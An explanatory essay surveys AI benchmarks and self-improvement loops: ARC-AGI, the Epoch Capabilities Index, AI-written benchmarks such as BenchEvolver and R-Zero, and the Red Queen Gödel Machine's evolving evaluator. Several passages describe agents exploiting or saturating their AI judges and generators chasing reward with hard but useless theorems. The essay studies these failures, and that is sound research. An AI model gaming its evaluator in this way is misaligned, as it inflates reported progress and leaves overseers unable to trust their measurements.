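Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on ARC data alone, with no text. Training and testing together took about four hours. Cognizant measured the 76% score itself, on the public puzzles of version 1. ARC Prize reported the results of the Tiny Recursive Model, a winner in its 2025 paper competition. Both models lost more than three-quarters of their score on version 2, whose puzzles combine rules, so even within one series, skill at one benchmark carried over poorly to the next.

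Entrants in the 2025 competition on version 2 did better with systems that learn during the test. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the refinement loop the year's main theme. In this loop, a system proposes a solution to a puzzle, gets feedback on it and tries again. The top entry, which scored 24%, trained a small language model on invented practice puzzles and trained it further during the test.

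For version 3, ARC Prize made the private games harder than the 25 public ones and gave them different mechanics, but developers could still practise on the format. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to make a large jump on version 3, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed it after the format had become public. ARC Prize attributed the jump to better logical reasoning. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, his own private set of interactive puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with two other models that it had clearly beaten or might have been expected to beat. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move when a game used common mechanics, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

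Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The scoring formula could account for part of the difference, because it squares the ratio of a person's actions to the agent's. An agent that goes from taking four times as many actions as a person to taking twice as many raises its score on a level from 6.25% to 25%. Without the squaring, its score would only double. The formula can't explain why Opus 5 did worse on the unfamiliar combination.

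When AI systems master a version of ARC-AGI, ARC Prize usually releases a new one. It acknowledges that the games in version 3 have closed-ended goals and fixed mechanics, and says it is exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* already calls a test of open-ended innovation ARC-AGI-4, but ARC Prize's September post announced no fourth version. Such a test would be an odd successor because its designers would need a way to score inventions they had not thought of themselves, a problem open-endedness researchers have faced for years.

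### One number for many benchmarks

The case for general ability doesn't depend on ARC-AGI. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in different subjects. Epoch AI uses this pattern to combine results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The index borrows a method from school testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which says how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The expected score is

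score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Here are three imaginary models and two benchmarks with α = 1:

| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark (D = 0) | Hard benchmark (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 | 73% | 12% |
| Middle | 3 | 95% | 50% |
| New | 5 | 99% | 88% |

In practice, Epoch AI has only the scores, and a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce them. Not every model has to take every benchmark. If the old model took only the easy benchmark and the new model took only the hard one, they can still be compared through the middle model, which took both. Only differences between values matter, so Epoch fixes the scale with reference models. The method puts a succession of benchmarks on a single scale, and each harder benchmark extends the range that the scale can measure.

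A single capability number cannot fit every model's scores. Suppose a model scores 95% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. The first score implies a capability of 3 and the second a capability of 1. A compromise of 2 predicts 88% and 27%, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. The index treats the leftover errors as noise, but they may arise because the model has one skill and lacks another. GPT-5.6 Sol's July scores of 92.5% on version 2 of ARC-AGI and 7.8% on version 3 left an error of this kind.

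If one number predicts most scores well, then you can roughly predict a model's results on some benchmarks from its results on others. This rules out the idea that benchmarks measure completely unrelated things, but it doesn't prove that improving at one task causes improvement at another. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies also rise together, but only because both increase with age.

AI developers could produce the same pattern without any transfer between skills. If a company trained ten unrelated skills separately and doubled its spending on each every year, all ten scores would rise together. A single number would summarise them well, even though practice at one skill did nothing for the other nine. This scenario is realistic because developers buy tasks in many fields at once in the market for training environments. But they also train each new model with more computing power and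 more text, which could raise every score by improving a general ability. The index can't distinguish between these causes.

### A string of skills

On the opposing view, models can become good at any skill developers choose, but not at every skill. Developers pick a skill, collect tasks, build an automatic reward and train the model. This works so often that it looks like general ability, but people have to repeat the process for each new skill.

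ARC Prize took a similar position when it launched version 3. *ARC-AGI-3* sets out two conditions for today's reasoning models to automate a field: the underlying model must know enough about it, and the field must provide exact feedback on what is correct. ARC Prize argued that human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of a field in the same way. Astra's results in September weakened this argument, since the benchmark's private games required very little specialised knowledge. They did not refute it, because most work lacks the clear signal of success that a game gives when you win.

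A self-improvement loop could still make substantial progress by adding one skill after another. Suppose there are 500 skills worth having and each needs 1,000 training tasks. At the reported prices of $200 to $2,000 a task, they would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, which the largest developers could afford. Specialised models could also pass work to each other, so that together they appeared general. But somebody has to name the 500 skills first, so Lehman and Stanley's objection about deception still applies.

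People who are more optimistic about successive benchmarks reply that choosing and stating a problem takes less understanding than solving it. A student confused by a textbook can write down a question before knowing the answer. If models could do this in any field, each solved problem would prepare them to state a harder one, and they could add new benchmarks to the series themselves. Sceptics doubt that this is one general skill. Writing a good tax law exercise requires knowing which mistakes matter in tax law and noticing when a student has learned a trick that works only in the exercise.

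### Benchmarks and real work

If benchmark scores reflected a broad general ability, they should predict how useful a model is at work. They have often overstated that usefulness, a mismatch known as the benchmark-reality gap. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would solve questions like GPQA's, he would have expected much larger effects on the economy and society than occurred when models scored about 50%. He thinks long, messy work may be inherently difficult to capture in a benchmark.

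Burnham's example is GDPval, an OpenAI test with tasks from many kinds of office work. Its designers hoped it would give early warning of automation, and he guessed that they had spent millions of dollars on it. Models came close to saturating it without a matching change in productivity statistics, but Burnham thinks it was a mistake to expect one. Each GDPval task comes with the files it needs and ends in a single output, usually a document. A high score shows that a worker can hand such self-contained tasks to a model, which matches Burnham's own experience. Real jobs also involve finding out what needs doing and dealing with whatever goes wrong.

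The Remote Labor Index is also meant to represent paid work on a computer, but it gave a very different estimate of how much of that work AI could do. It uses real jobs from Upwork, a website for freelancers, and people judge whether the customer would have accepted the AI's output. At the time of the podcast, models were not even close to meeting that standard. One model, asked to draw the Superman logo, submitted an unrecognisable blob. Many of the jobs call for images and other media, so the difference between the benchmarks may come from models' weak visual skills.

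Burnham is more optimistic than his colleague about how far skills transfer. Coding agents are useful for many tasks that don't resemble any public benchmark, which looks like transfer. But he concedes that AI companies may be training on far more kinds of task than outsiders can see. In that case, the agents would have been trained on the tasks they seem to generalise to.

### Telling the two apart

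On the podcast, Burnham suggested keeping two benchmarks hidden, one of boring office work and one of video games, and seeing whether scores on both improve at the same time. Simultaneous progress would suggest that something general was emerging. But he noted that an AI developer might happen to have bought a training environment that resembles one of the hidden benchmarks. New ideas are hard to come by, and a benchmark author and a supplier of training environments may well have the same one.

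A developer could run a stricter version, because it controls the training. It would train one copy of a model only on office work and another only on games, using the same amount of computing for each, and then give both copies both hidden tests. Suppose the original model scores 20% on each test. If the copy trained on office work reaches 50% on office work and 35% on games, half of its gain has carried over to games, which it never practised. If it reaches only 21% on games, almost none of the gain has carried over.

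Chollet's definition points to how much practice a system needs to learn the next task, and this is even more relevant to a succession of benchmarks. If a model needs 10,000 attempts to master its first new field, 3,000 for the second and 1,000 for the third, each benchmark is making the later ones easier to learn from. If it needs 10,000 every time, the succession is only adding skills. Some small results are encouraging. The XLand agents learned new games much faster than agents trained from scratch, and the Hyperagents made a quicker start on a new task after practice on others, though people chose the range of tasks in both cases.

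The companies that develop leading models keep the necessary records private. Outsiders can measure how well Astra plays a hidden game, but only OpenAI knows how many similar games Astra had already played.

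## Benchmarks written by AI systems

People wrote or chose nearly all the targets described so far, and the harder ones took more of their time. AI systems can now do much of this work cheaply. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) gives agents a written description of the desired software tasks. The agents find suitable cases and build a working test for each, which takes 36 minutes and costs $0.79 per task on average. The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's tasks spent over 40 hours on each one.

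BenchMeUp's agents check that a task runs, but Bouzenia and Pradel say the task's validity still needs checking in other ways. The agents also don't try to make each set of tasks harder than the last, which a self-improvement loop would need. Three other systems do make tasks harder, and each gets its correct answers from a different source.

### Searching for weak topics

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, treat writing a benchmark as an optimisation problem. The user says what the benchmark should be like, and the program turns each wish into a number:

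- **Salience:** the topic must matter. For factual questions, its Wikipedia article needs at least 500,000 views.
- **Difficulty:** the error rate of the best existing model.
- **Separability:** the average distance between the models' scores and their mean.
- **Novelty:** one minus the rank correlation between the models' scores and the scores that older benchmarks would predict.

The program searches salient topics for the one with the highest value of novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability. If three models score 50%, 60% and 70% on a topic with a novelty of 0.4, its difficulty is 0.3 and its separability is 0.067, for a total of about 1.37.

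GPT-4 writes the questions and a second model answers them:

1. GPT-4 proposes five topics, and the program drops any that aren't salient.
2. GPT-4 reads Wikipedia articles on each remaining topic and writes 50 questions whose answers the articles support.
3. The second model answers without seeing the articles.
4. GPT-4 sees the score on each topic and proposes five more that should be harder.
5. After eight rounds, the program applies the full formula to every topic, and GPT-4 writes a larger set on the winner.

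For mathematics, GPT-4 writes Python code that calculates the answer, and the second model must answer without Python. GPT-4 can therefore write questions that it might get wrong without the code.

A run of AutoBencher costs about $15. The best model's error rate was 10% on human-written history questions and 44% on AutoBencher's. For economics, the rates were 6% and 32%. Li and colleagues report an average increase in difficulty of 22%, although by their figures the human-written multilingual questions were much harder than AutoBencher's. Human checkers found errors in 5% of AutoBencher's answers, about the same rate as in some human-written datasets.

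Some of the weaknesses were narrow. Gemini Pro usually ranked sixth in economics but came sixteenth on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. This is useful to know about Gemini Pro, but a self-improvement loop that tried to fix such weaknesses might mostly teach the model more facts.

### Adjusting a template

*Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) starts from a human-written template. In one template, particles move and rotate on a square board, and the task is to work out where they end up. Its parameters include the size of the board and the number of moves.

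A strong model, the designer, chooses the parameters. A simulator then generates puzzles and calculates the answers, and the model under test tries to solve them. If the user wants a score of 50% and the model gets 70%, the designer sees this and might choose a larger board or more moves. After ten rounds, the system keeps the parameters that produced the score closest to the desired one.

When GPT-5 designed the benchmarks, the final versions missed the desired score by an average of 5 points on the board puzzles, 9 on arithmetic and 13 on airline customer service. A random search that reused promising settings missed by 8, 13 and 21 points. Dsouza and colleagues describe the improvement over their baselines as two- to fourfold, but they repeated each experiment only three times. On the board puzzles, the margins of error were larger than the average misses, so GPT-5's advantage there could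 be due to chance.

Either way, people can get a test of roughly the difficulty they want without writing new questions, but only on what the template covers. A model that learned to track any number of particles on any board would have mastered every benchmark the board template could produce.

### Rewriting the solution first

*BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a system that starts from an existing programming problem and its solution. A model first rewrites the solution into a program that does something harder. It then writes a problem that the new program solves, and the system runs the program to get the correct outputs.

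One of the original problems gives the solver a list of numbers and a permitted range for each position, and asks how many lists stay within the ranges and have the same differences between neighbours as the given list. BenchEvolver changed "difference" to XOR, an operation that compares two numbers in binary and writes 1 wherever their digits differ. For example, 1 is 001 and 2 is 010, so 1 XOR 2 is 011, or 3.

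For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the rule determines the rest of a new list once you choose its first number, so you only have to find which first numbers work.

| Original number | Permitted range | First numbers allowed, differences | First numbers allowed, XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 3 to 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 6 |
| 4 | 4 to 5 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |

Both 1 and 2 satisfy every row with differences, so the answer is 2, but only 1 does with XOR, which makes the answer 1. The original problem is easy on long lists because the allowed first numbers always form an unbroken range, and a program only has to find where the ranges overlap. XOR breaks up the ranges, as the third row shows. A list can have 100,000 entries with values up to a billion, so trying every first number would take too long, and the new solution has to work through the binary digits instead.

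The rewritten program could still be wrong, or the problem statement might not match it. BenchEvolver therefore has a model write a second, slow solution from the statement alone, and has a model predict the example outputs from the same statement. If the program, the slow solution and the predictions disagree, the system tries to repair the problem up to three times before discarding it. It also runs the slow solution on the hidden tests that are small enough for it to handle.

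SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, rarely allows a slow solution of this kind. A model tries to solve each new SciCode task from its statement up to three times, and its best attempt has to pass at least half the tests. This check can reveal information missing from the statement, but not a scientific mistake that both solutions share.

Claude Opus 4.7 judged as valid 90% to 98% of the problems evolved from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and 89% to 98% of those evolved from SciCode. For a version of the system that wrote the problem statement first, the LiveCodeBench figure was only 79%.

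The evolved problems were much harder. Each model made four attempts per problem, and the table shows how often an attempt succeeded.

| Model | Medium, original | Medium, evolved | Hard, original | Hard, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 80.0% | 97.1% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 78.6% | 96.5% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95.7% | 59.3% | 79.7% | 21.7% |
| Average of eight models | 96.5% | 69.6% | 87.0% | 45.7% |

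BenchEvolver keeps a problem only if its target models do worse on it than on the original, so their scores were bound to fall. But GPT-5.5's score also fell, even though it was not a target model. Scores on SciCode also dropped substantially, although the paper shows this only in a chart.

To test whether the problems were useful for training, the researchers had a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, both write problems and train on them. It started with 880 LiveCodeBench problems and wrote 586 harder versions of 404 that it could already solve reliably.

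| Training problems | LiveCodeBench v6 Hard | LiveCodeBench-Pro Easy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 64.6% |
| 880 originals | 45.1% | 70.8% |
| 586 evolved | 47.6% | 71.8% |
| Both | 48.7% | 72.9% |

Adding the evolved problems raised scores by 3.6 points on one test and 2.1 on the other, or about three more problems solved out of 80 and two out of 96. The scores are also somewhat inflated because they come from the best point in training, averaged over two runs. But the 586 evolved problems improved the model at least as much as the 880 originals did, so the benefit did not come only from having more problems.

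The researchers ran this loop once. They left further rounds, in which the improved model would write the next set of problems and then be trained on them, to future work.

### Models that set their own training tasks

In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) also ran a single round. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B, first explored a set of tools, such as those of a simulated online shop. It then wrote tasks, each with an instruction, a program to check the result, a sample solution and three examples of failure. A filter kept a task only if the checking program accepted the solution and rejected all three failures.

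Only 5.2% of the proposed tasks were accepted. After training on 800 of them, the model's average success rate on existing tests in four settings rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. Zhou and colleagues found that the model mostly learned skills specific to each setting and did not become a better agent in general.

R-Zero repeats the cycle, with one model writing mathematics questions and another solving them. Nobody supplies answers, so the solver tries each question several times and its most common answer becomes the answer key. If a fraction p of the attempts agree with that answer, the question writer gets a reward of 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for repetition. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 if half the attempts agree and 0.2 if 90% do. This favours questions at the edge of the solver's ability, where its most common answer is also less likely to be right.

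*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model and tested it on 500 held-out problems.

| Round | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

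The gains stopped after round 4 and then reversed. The model found fewer ways to solve each problem, and there were more problems it couldn't solve even with eight attempts. Wang and colleagues followed six methods for 15 rounds, and all six improved, levelled off and then declined.

Some systems check answers by running code instead of taking a vote. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes how Absolute Zero generates tasks based on small programs and runs the code to check solutions. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes SSR, in which one model puts bugs into software and then fixes them. Reliable answers may not be enough to prevent collapse, though. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), models predicted what short programs would print. When the researchers removed the filter that decided which tasks entered training, performance collapsed permanently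 under every reward they tried.

The most encouraging long run of 2026 comes from Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 theorems to prove in Lean, and each round worked like this:

1. For every theorem that is still unsolved, a copy of the model called the Conjecturer writes an easier, related one.
2. Another copy, the Solver, tries the originals and the new theorems eight times each, and Lean checks the proofs.
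3. A third copy, the Guide, scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity.
4. The Solver learns from its correct proofs. The Conjecturer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by the share of attempts that failed, or zero if the theorem was impossible or among the easiest 30%.

Suppose the Solver proves a clear, relevant theorem in two of eight attempts, and the Guide scores it 0.9. The reward is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.68. A convoluted theorem that the Solver proves in only one of eight attempts, with a Guide score of 0.2, earns 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.18. Without the Guide, the convoluted theorem would earn the Conjecturer a higher reward than the clear one.

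The Solver was still improving late in the run. After 200 rounds it had solved more of the theorems than a model almost 100 times larger could solve with four attempts at each. But the Solver had made 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes, so the comparison doesn't show that it had become better at proving theorems than the larger model. The curve that Bailey and colleagues fitted to the results eventually levels off, at a solve rate 7% higher than the one they predict for ordinary reinforcement learning.

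### Does AI authorship remove the bottleneck?

Using AI to write benchmarks has already removed much of the labour of producing the next set of tasks. It is less clear whether the tasks stay good when nobody reviews them.

Some AI-written tasks will have wrong answers or no possible answer. Even after applying all their filters, Zhou and colleagues found instructions such as "Help me return one of my latest orders", which doesn't say which order. As in Adversarial NLI, such faults make up a growing share of a model's apparent errors as it improves. But a system like BenchEvolver can limit that share by continually replacing tasks before the model masters them. If 5% of tasks are faulty and the model always fails about half of the set, the faulty tasks account for at most about a tenth of its failures. This works only if the share of faulty tasks doesn't rise as the tasks get harder, and one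 round of BenchEvolver isn't enough to establish that.

An author can challenge a solver without being stronger than it. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hard evolved problems, yet its own score fell from 96.5% to 56.8%. Building a problem around a solution is often easier than finding the solution from the problem, just as multiplying two large primes is easier than factoring their product. AutoBencher gives the author a similar advantage by showing it documents that the solver can't see. The author must still be able to write the solution, so a weak model can produce only certain kinds of hard problem. Stronger models should therefore be better authors, which would help the supply of hard problems keep up with the solvers.

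A hard task may not be worth learning. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the share of new theorems whose conclusions joined several statements with "or" rose to over 80%. These theorems were hard enough to earn a reward but did not help the Solver with the originals. A milder example is an AutoBencher question about the probability of drawing an odd number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and then an even number from 2, 4, 6 and 8. The answer key correctly gives 1, but the question is hardly worth including because every number in the first list is odd and every number in the second is even.

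The Guide is the best remedy so far. It could be a copy of the model rather than a stronger one, because it only had to recognise ugly or irrelevant theorems. But Bailey and colleagues first had to read many generated problems, identify flaws and rewrite the Guide's instructions. They also kept the Guide fixed during training, whereas a longer succession of benchmarks might need a judge that improves too. A more direct check is to train a model on the tasks and see whether it gets better at something else. BenchEvolver did this, but each training run took about 40 hours and cost $800, so it would be an expensive way to choose between individual tasks.

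Variety is harder to protect because tasks can look more different than they are. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that systems which avoid repetition within a round may return to old kinds of question in later rounds, or use new wording to test the same reasoning. BenchEvolver records the ideas it has used across all its problems and requires a larger gain in difficulty when it repeats one. Six experts in competitive programming found 30 categories of algorithm in the evolved problems they reviewed, compared with 19 in the originals, which is good evidence of variety within programming contests. However, one series of problems asks for the largest number that appears only once, first in a list, then in part of a list, then along a path through a tree. Each step needs a better algorithm, but the problems all still belong to programming contests. If some distant advance depends on a different kind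 of skill, Lehman and Stanley's objection applies to an AI author as much as to a human one.

### From supply to open-endedness

A system's open-endedness doesn't depend on whether AI or a person writes the questions. If a developer uses a test written by AutoBencher for a year, that test is still a fixed benchmark, though it cost less to make. The template method can adapt to each new model, but only within the limits of its template. Bailey and colleagues' system adapts every round, but its Conjecturer writes problems only for theorems that remain unsolved. If the Solver proved all 3,323, the Conjecturer would have nothing to write until a person supplied more theorems.

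R-Zero has no such list, so it is a better candidate for open-endedness. Wang and colleagues measured something close to the novelty in Hughes and colleagues' definition. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it was at predicting the next round's. The difference reached zero in round 3, so by this measure R-Zero stopped producing anything new one round before accuracy peaked.

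The measure compares each round only with the one before. A system that alternated between algebra and geometry could look new in every round, although an observer who remembered the whole history would soon stop being surprised. So passing this test would not be enough to show open-endedness.

Low novelty does work as a warning. When Wang and colleagues stopped each of the six methods once novelty had stayed low for two rounds, average accuracy was 46.3% instead of 39.0%. Their own improved method eventually stopped making progress on problems the model had written itself. When they added outside problems similar to those the model got wrong, the model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.6% to 55.7%.

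BenchEvolver could become open-ended because each accepted problem can be the starting point for a harder one, with no final list to complete. To show that it had become open-ended, the improved model would have to keep writing problems different from all earlier ones, and training on them would have to keep improving its results on tests the system had not written. People could still supply those tests to measure progress, while the system chose what to learn next.

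## The Red Queen Gödel Machine: an evaluator that improves with the agent

The judge in Bailey and colleagues' system, which decided whether new theorems were worth proving, stayed the same throughout training. A fixed judge can saturate just as a benchmark can. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes a run in which an AI agent wrote research papers and a fixed AI reviewer accepted or rejected them. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the agent's test papers, so its decisions could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one.

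The Red Queen Gödel Machine, first published in June 2026 and later revised, replaces the reviewer during the search. Its name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that a species has to keep adapting because the species around it adapt too. The method suits work that people have graded but no program can grade. For example, conferences have accepted and rejected many papers, but no script can tell whether a new paper is good.

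### One epoch of the search

The search builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. Each workspace in its archive has a task agent and a meta-agent, as in Hyperagents, plus an evaluator that judges the task agent's kind of work. For research papers, the task agent is a writer and the evaluator is a reviewer. The search repeats four steps:

1. **Freeze.** One reviewer becomes the official judge and stays fixed for a period called an epoch.
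2. **Search.** The system either edits a workspace, chosen by its clade score, or tests one on a single task. The official judge accepts or rejects the writers' papers. Meanwhile the system tests the other reviewers on a ground-truth anchor, a fixed set of examples with trusted answers.
3. **Replace.** At a checkpoint, the reviewer with the best score on the anchor becomes the official judge. The old judge stays if there is a tie.
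4. **Erase.** The system deletes every score that depended on the old judge and recalculates the rankings.

The anchor for reviewers was 100 papers, half accepted by human reviewers and half rejected. The anchor for graders of olympiad mathematics was 100 proofs that people had marked. Freezing the judge makes scores within an epoch comparable, because a rise in a writer's acceptance rate can't come from the reviewer becoming more lenient.

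The system ranks reviewers by the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution over each reviewer's accuracy, where S and F are its numbers of correct and incorrect verdicts. The distribution narrows as verdicts accumulate. The Huxley-Gödel Machine ranked its final agents in the same cautious way.

| Correct verdicts | Raw accuracy | Score at the 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 64% |
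| 80 of 100 | 80% | 73% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 84% |

The reviewer with 80 correct verdicts out of 100 therefore ranks above the one with 9 out of 10. If the second reviewer stayed 90% accurate over 100 papers, it would rank higher.

Iacob and colleagues prove that if the system scored every candidate on the whole anchor, each new judge would be strictly better on it than the last. This would limit the number of times the judge could be replaced. On an anchor of 100 equally weighted examples, each new judge would have to get at least one more right, so there could be at most 100 replacements. If the scores were instead estimates that were off by up to 3 percentage points, a new judge could be at most 6 points worse than the last.

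### Erasing scores without re-scoring everything

Suppose a coding agent has passed 12 of 20 tests, and the old code reviewer approved 18 of its 20 patches (proposed changes to a program). When a new reviewer replaces the old one, the system keeps the test results and the patches but discards the 18 approvals. The new reviewer judges the patches only if the search returns to that agent.

In a control run that kept the old scores, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement (the rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or above). Erasure clearly changes the direction of the search, but it is less clear that it leads to better judges. Reviewers reached 95.0% accuracy on the anchor with erasure and 92.9% without it, with margins of error of about 10 points.

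Re-scoring could become very expensive. If the system replaced its judge after every evaluation and re-scored everything each time, 1,000 evaluations would require 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 1,000 re-scorings, or about 500,000. The system instead spaces its checkpoints so that each comes r times as late as the one before. For a budget of B evaluations, the total number of re-scorings is then at most

rB / (r − 1)

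With r = 2 and B = 1,000, the limit is 2,000. The checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 evaluations, and those numbers add up to only 1,023. More frequent checkpoints require more work, and with r = 1.1 the limit would be 11,000.

The drawback of doubling the gaps is that the last judge remains in use for 488 of the 1,000 evaluations in this example. An agent that finds a weakness in that judge early could exploit it for nearly half the run.

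Scoring still uses the most tokens, about two-thirds of the total in the runs with GPT-5.5. Using a cheaper model to review papers cut the cost of one search to about one-thirteenth, with nearly the same accuracy. Co-author Nic Lane called this "a narrow result" in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* and warned against overstating it.

### Results against a fixed evaluator

The main baseline was a similar search with fixed evaluators. Each row of the table compares the best agents the two searches found.

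| Test | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, 28 held-out coding tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, 166 held-out coding tasks | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Papers accepted by a panel of AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Proofs given full marks by AI graders | 45.0% | 48.3% |
| Searches that taught a robot to jump | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

In a plain-language account from July 2026, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues described their results as early and based on short search runs. They added the DeepSWE result later. Except in the robot experiment, each comparison uses one run of each method.

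**Coding.** The DeepSWE percentages differ by two tasks, 23 versus 21. Both searches used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, which passed 68.8% in a standard harness. The benchmark already has tests, so the AI code reviewer only added a second check.

It isn't clear that this second opinion helped. The search replaced its code reviewer 11 times but had created its best coder before the fourth replacement. Every reviewer before the last one approved more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, and Iacob and colleagues concede that such verdicts gave the search almost no signal. Work on the reviewer may still have improved the coder, because 83% of the accepted edits to the code changed parts that the two shared.

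On Polyglot the gain was about three tasks, but the search used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens. A reviewer needs only a single query by default, whereas testing a coder requires running it on the whole task.

**Papers.** Each writer produced 100 papers, and four AI reviewers judged all of them.

| Origin of the AI reviewer | Accepted from the fixed-evaluator writer | Accepted from the Red Queen writer |
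|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1% | 5% |
| Hyperagents | 12% | 40% |
| Fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 86% |
| Red Queen search | 10% | 31% |

The best Red Queen writer took about five times as much searching to find as the baseline's. An earlier Red Queen writer, found with about as much searching as the baseline's, averaged 38.8%. All four reviewers preferred the Red Queen writer, so the improvement doesn't depend on the system's own reviewer. But they accepted from 5% to 86% of the same papers, so these rates are weak evidence of the papers' quality. No human expert read the papers. The writers also worked from the titles and abstracts of existing papers, so the panel was mostly judging how convincing the text was.

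**Proofs.** A hand-built prover still produced more complete solutions than the best Red Queen prover, getting full marks on 55.0% of problems compared with 48.3%. The July account and the revised paper both give these figures. The Red Queen prover had a higher average mark, 4.33 out of 7 against 4.07, because more of its proofs were nearly complete.

Even that lead depends on one of the three graders, which had evolved alongside the prover. It gave full marks to 60% of the prover's solutions, while the other two gave full marks to 40% and 45%. Without its scores, the Red Queen prover averaged 4.03 and the hand-built one averaged 4.08.

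*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) shows how much a bias shared by the agent's judge and the final grader can distort a test. Suppose an agent learns to exploit its judge until the judge overrates it by 5 points more than at the start. If the final grader shares 40% of that bias, the test will overstate the agent's improvement by 2 points, even on problems the agent has never seen.

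In the robot experiment, the evaluator didn't evolve. The agent wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the researchers made the task harder on a fixed schedule. They added walking tasks with an obstacle in the robot's path after 20 evaluations, and tasks with a wider obstacle after 50. In the final test, the agent had to write a reward function for jumping, a task the search had never used.

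All five searches with the obstacles produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five without them, and the average score was 19% higher. This small experiment bears directly on whether people can guide a loop by supplying successive targets, because a short series of harder walking tasks, planned in advance, seems to have improved the agent at a task outside the series.

### Does the judge need a changing agent?

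Iacob and colleagues isolated the effect of changing the official grader by running a control in which it stayed fixed, while the code for writing proofs and the code for grading them could still evolve. The full system's best grader agreed with human marks on 67.3% of proofs, compared with 65.7% for the control's. The full system's best prover averaged 3.60 out of 7, compared with 3.05 for the control's. The margins of error overlap widely in both comparisons.

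*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that an agent and its evaluator can help each other. A model rewrote the instructions of a problem solver and a grader in alternate rounds. On a set of finance questions, the grader's preferences between pairs of answers matched the benchmark's 67.9% of the time at first and 75.0% after both had evolved. When the solver stayed fixed, the grader reached only 68.8%. An improving solver apparently makes subtler mistakes, and the grader learns from having to find them.

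The grader also improved by about 10 points on a set of office tasks, but by less than a point on two other benchmarks. DUET rewrote the instructions without using trusted answers. By default, it used a labelled set to decide which versions to keep and when to stop, although a variant without this step performed about as well. But AI judges supplied the reference verdicts for both benchmarks where the grader clearly improved, and Gao and colleagues did not check those verdicts against human judgement.

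### The anchor as a ceiling

The anchor prevents the system from promoting a judge just because the agents have learned to please it, but it also limits what the judge can learn. If the people who labelled the anchor papers missed a type of statistical error, a reviewer that caught it would score lower than one that agreed with them. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a good anchor keeps evaluators accurate but confines them to its own distinction between good and bad work. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) makes the same point about self-improvement loops in general, whose progress is limited by the quality of whatever replaces human judgement.

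An anchor also loses value when a search uses it repeatedly. Chen and colleagues calculate that if none of 99 candidates is better than the original and only chance moves their scores, the search would still accept an average of 4.2 of them as improvements. If chance typically moves a score by 4 points, as it would for a reviewer with 80% accuracy on 100 papers, the final winner would appear to have gained about 10 points. The calculation treats the errors as independent, so it overstates the problem when all the reviewers judge the same papers.

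Iacob and colleagues kept another 100 papers out of the search to guard against this. On those papers, their most accurate reviewer scored 84%, while one from the fixed-evaluator search scored 88%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no evidence that replacing the official judge produced a more accurate reviewer. The results were better for proofs, where the Red Queen grader was the most accurate of those tested, and finding it took a third as much searching as finding the baseline's grader.

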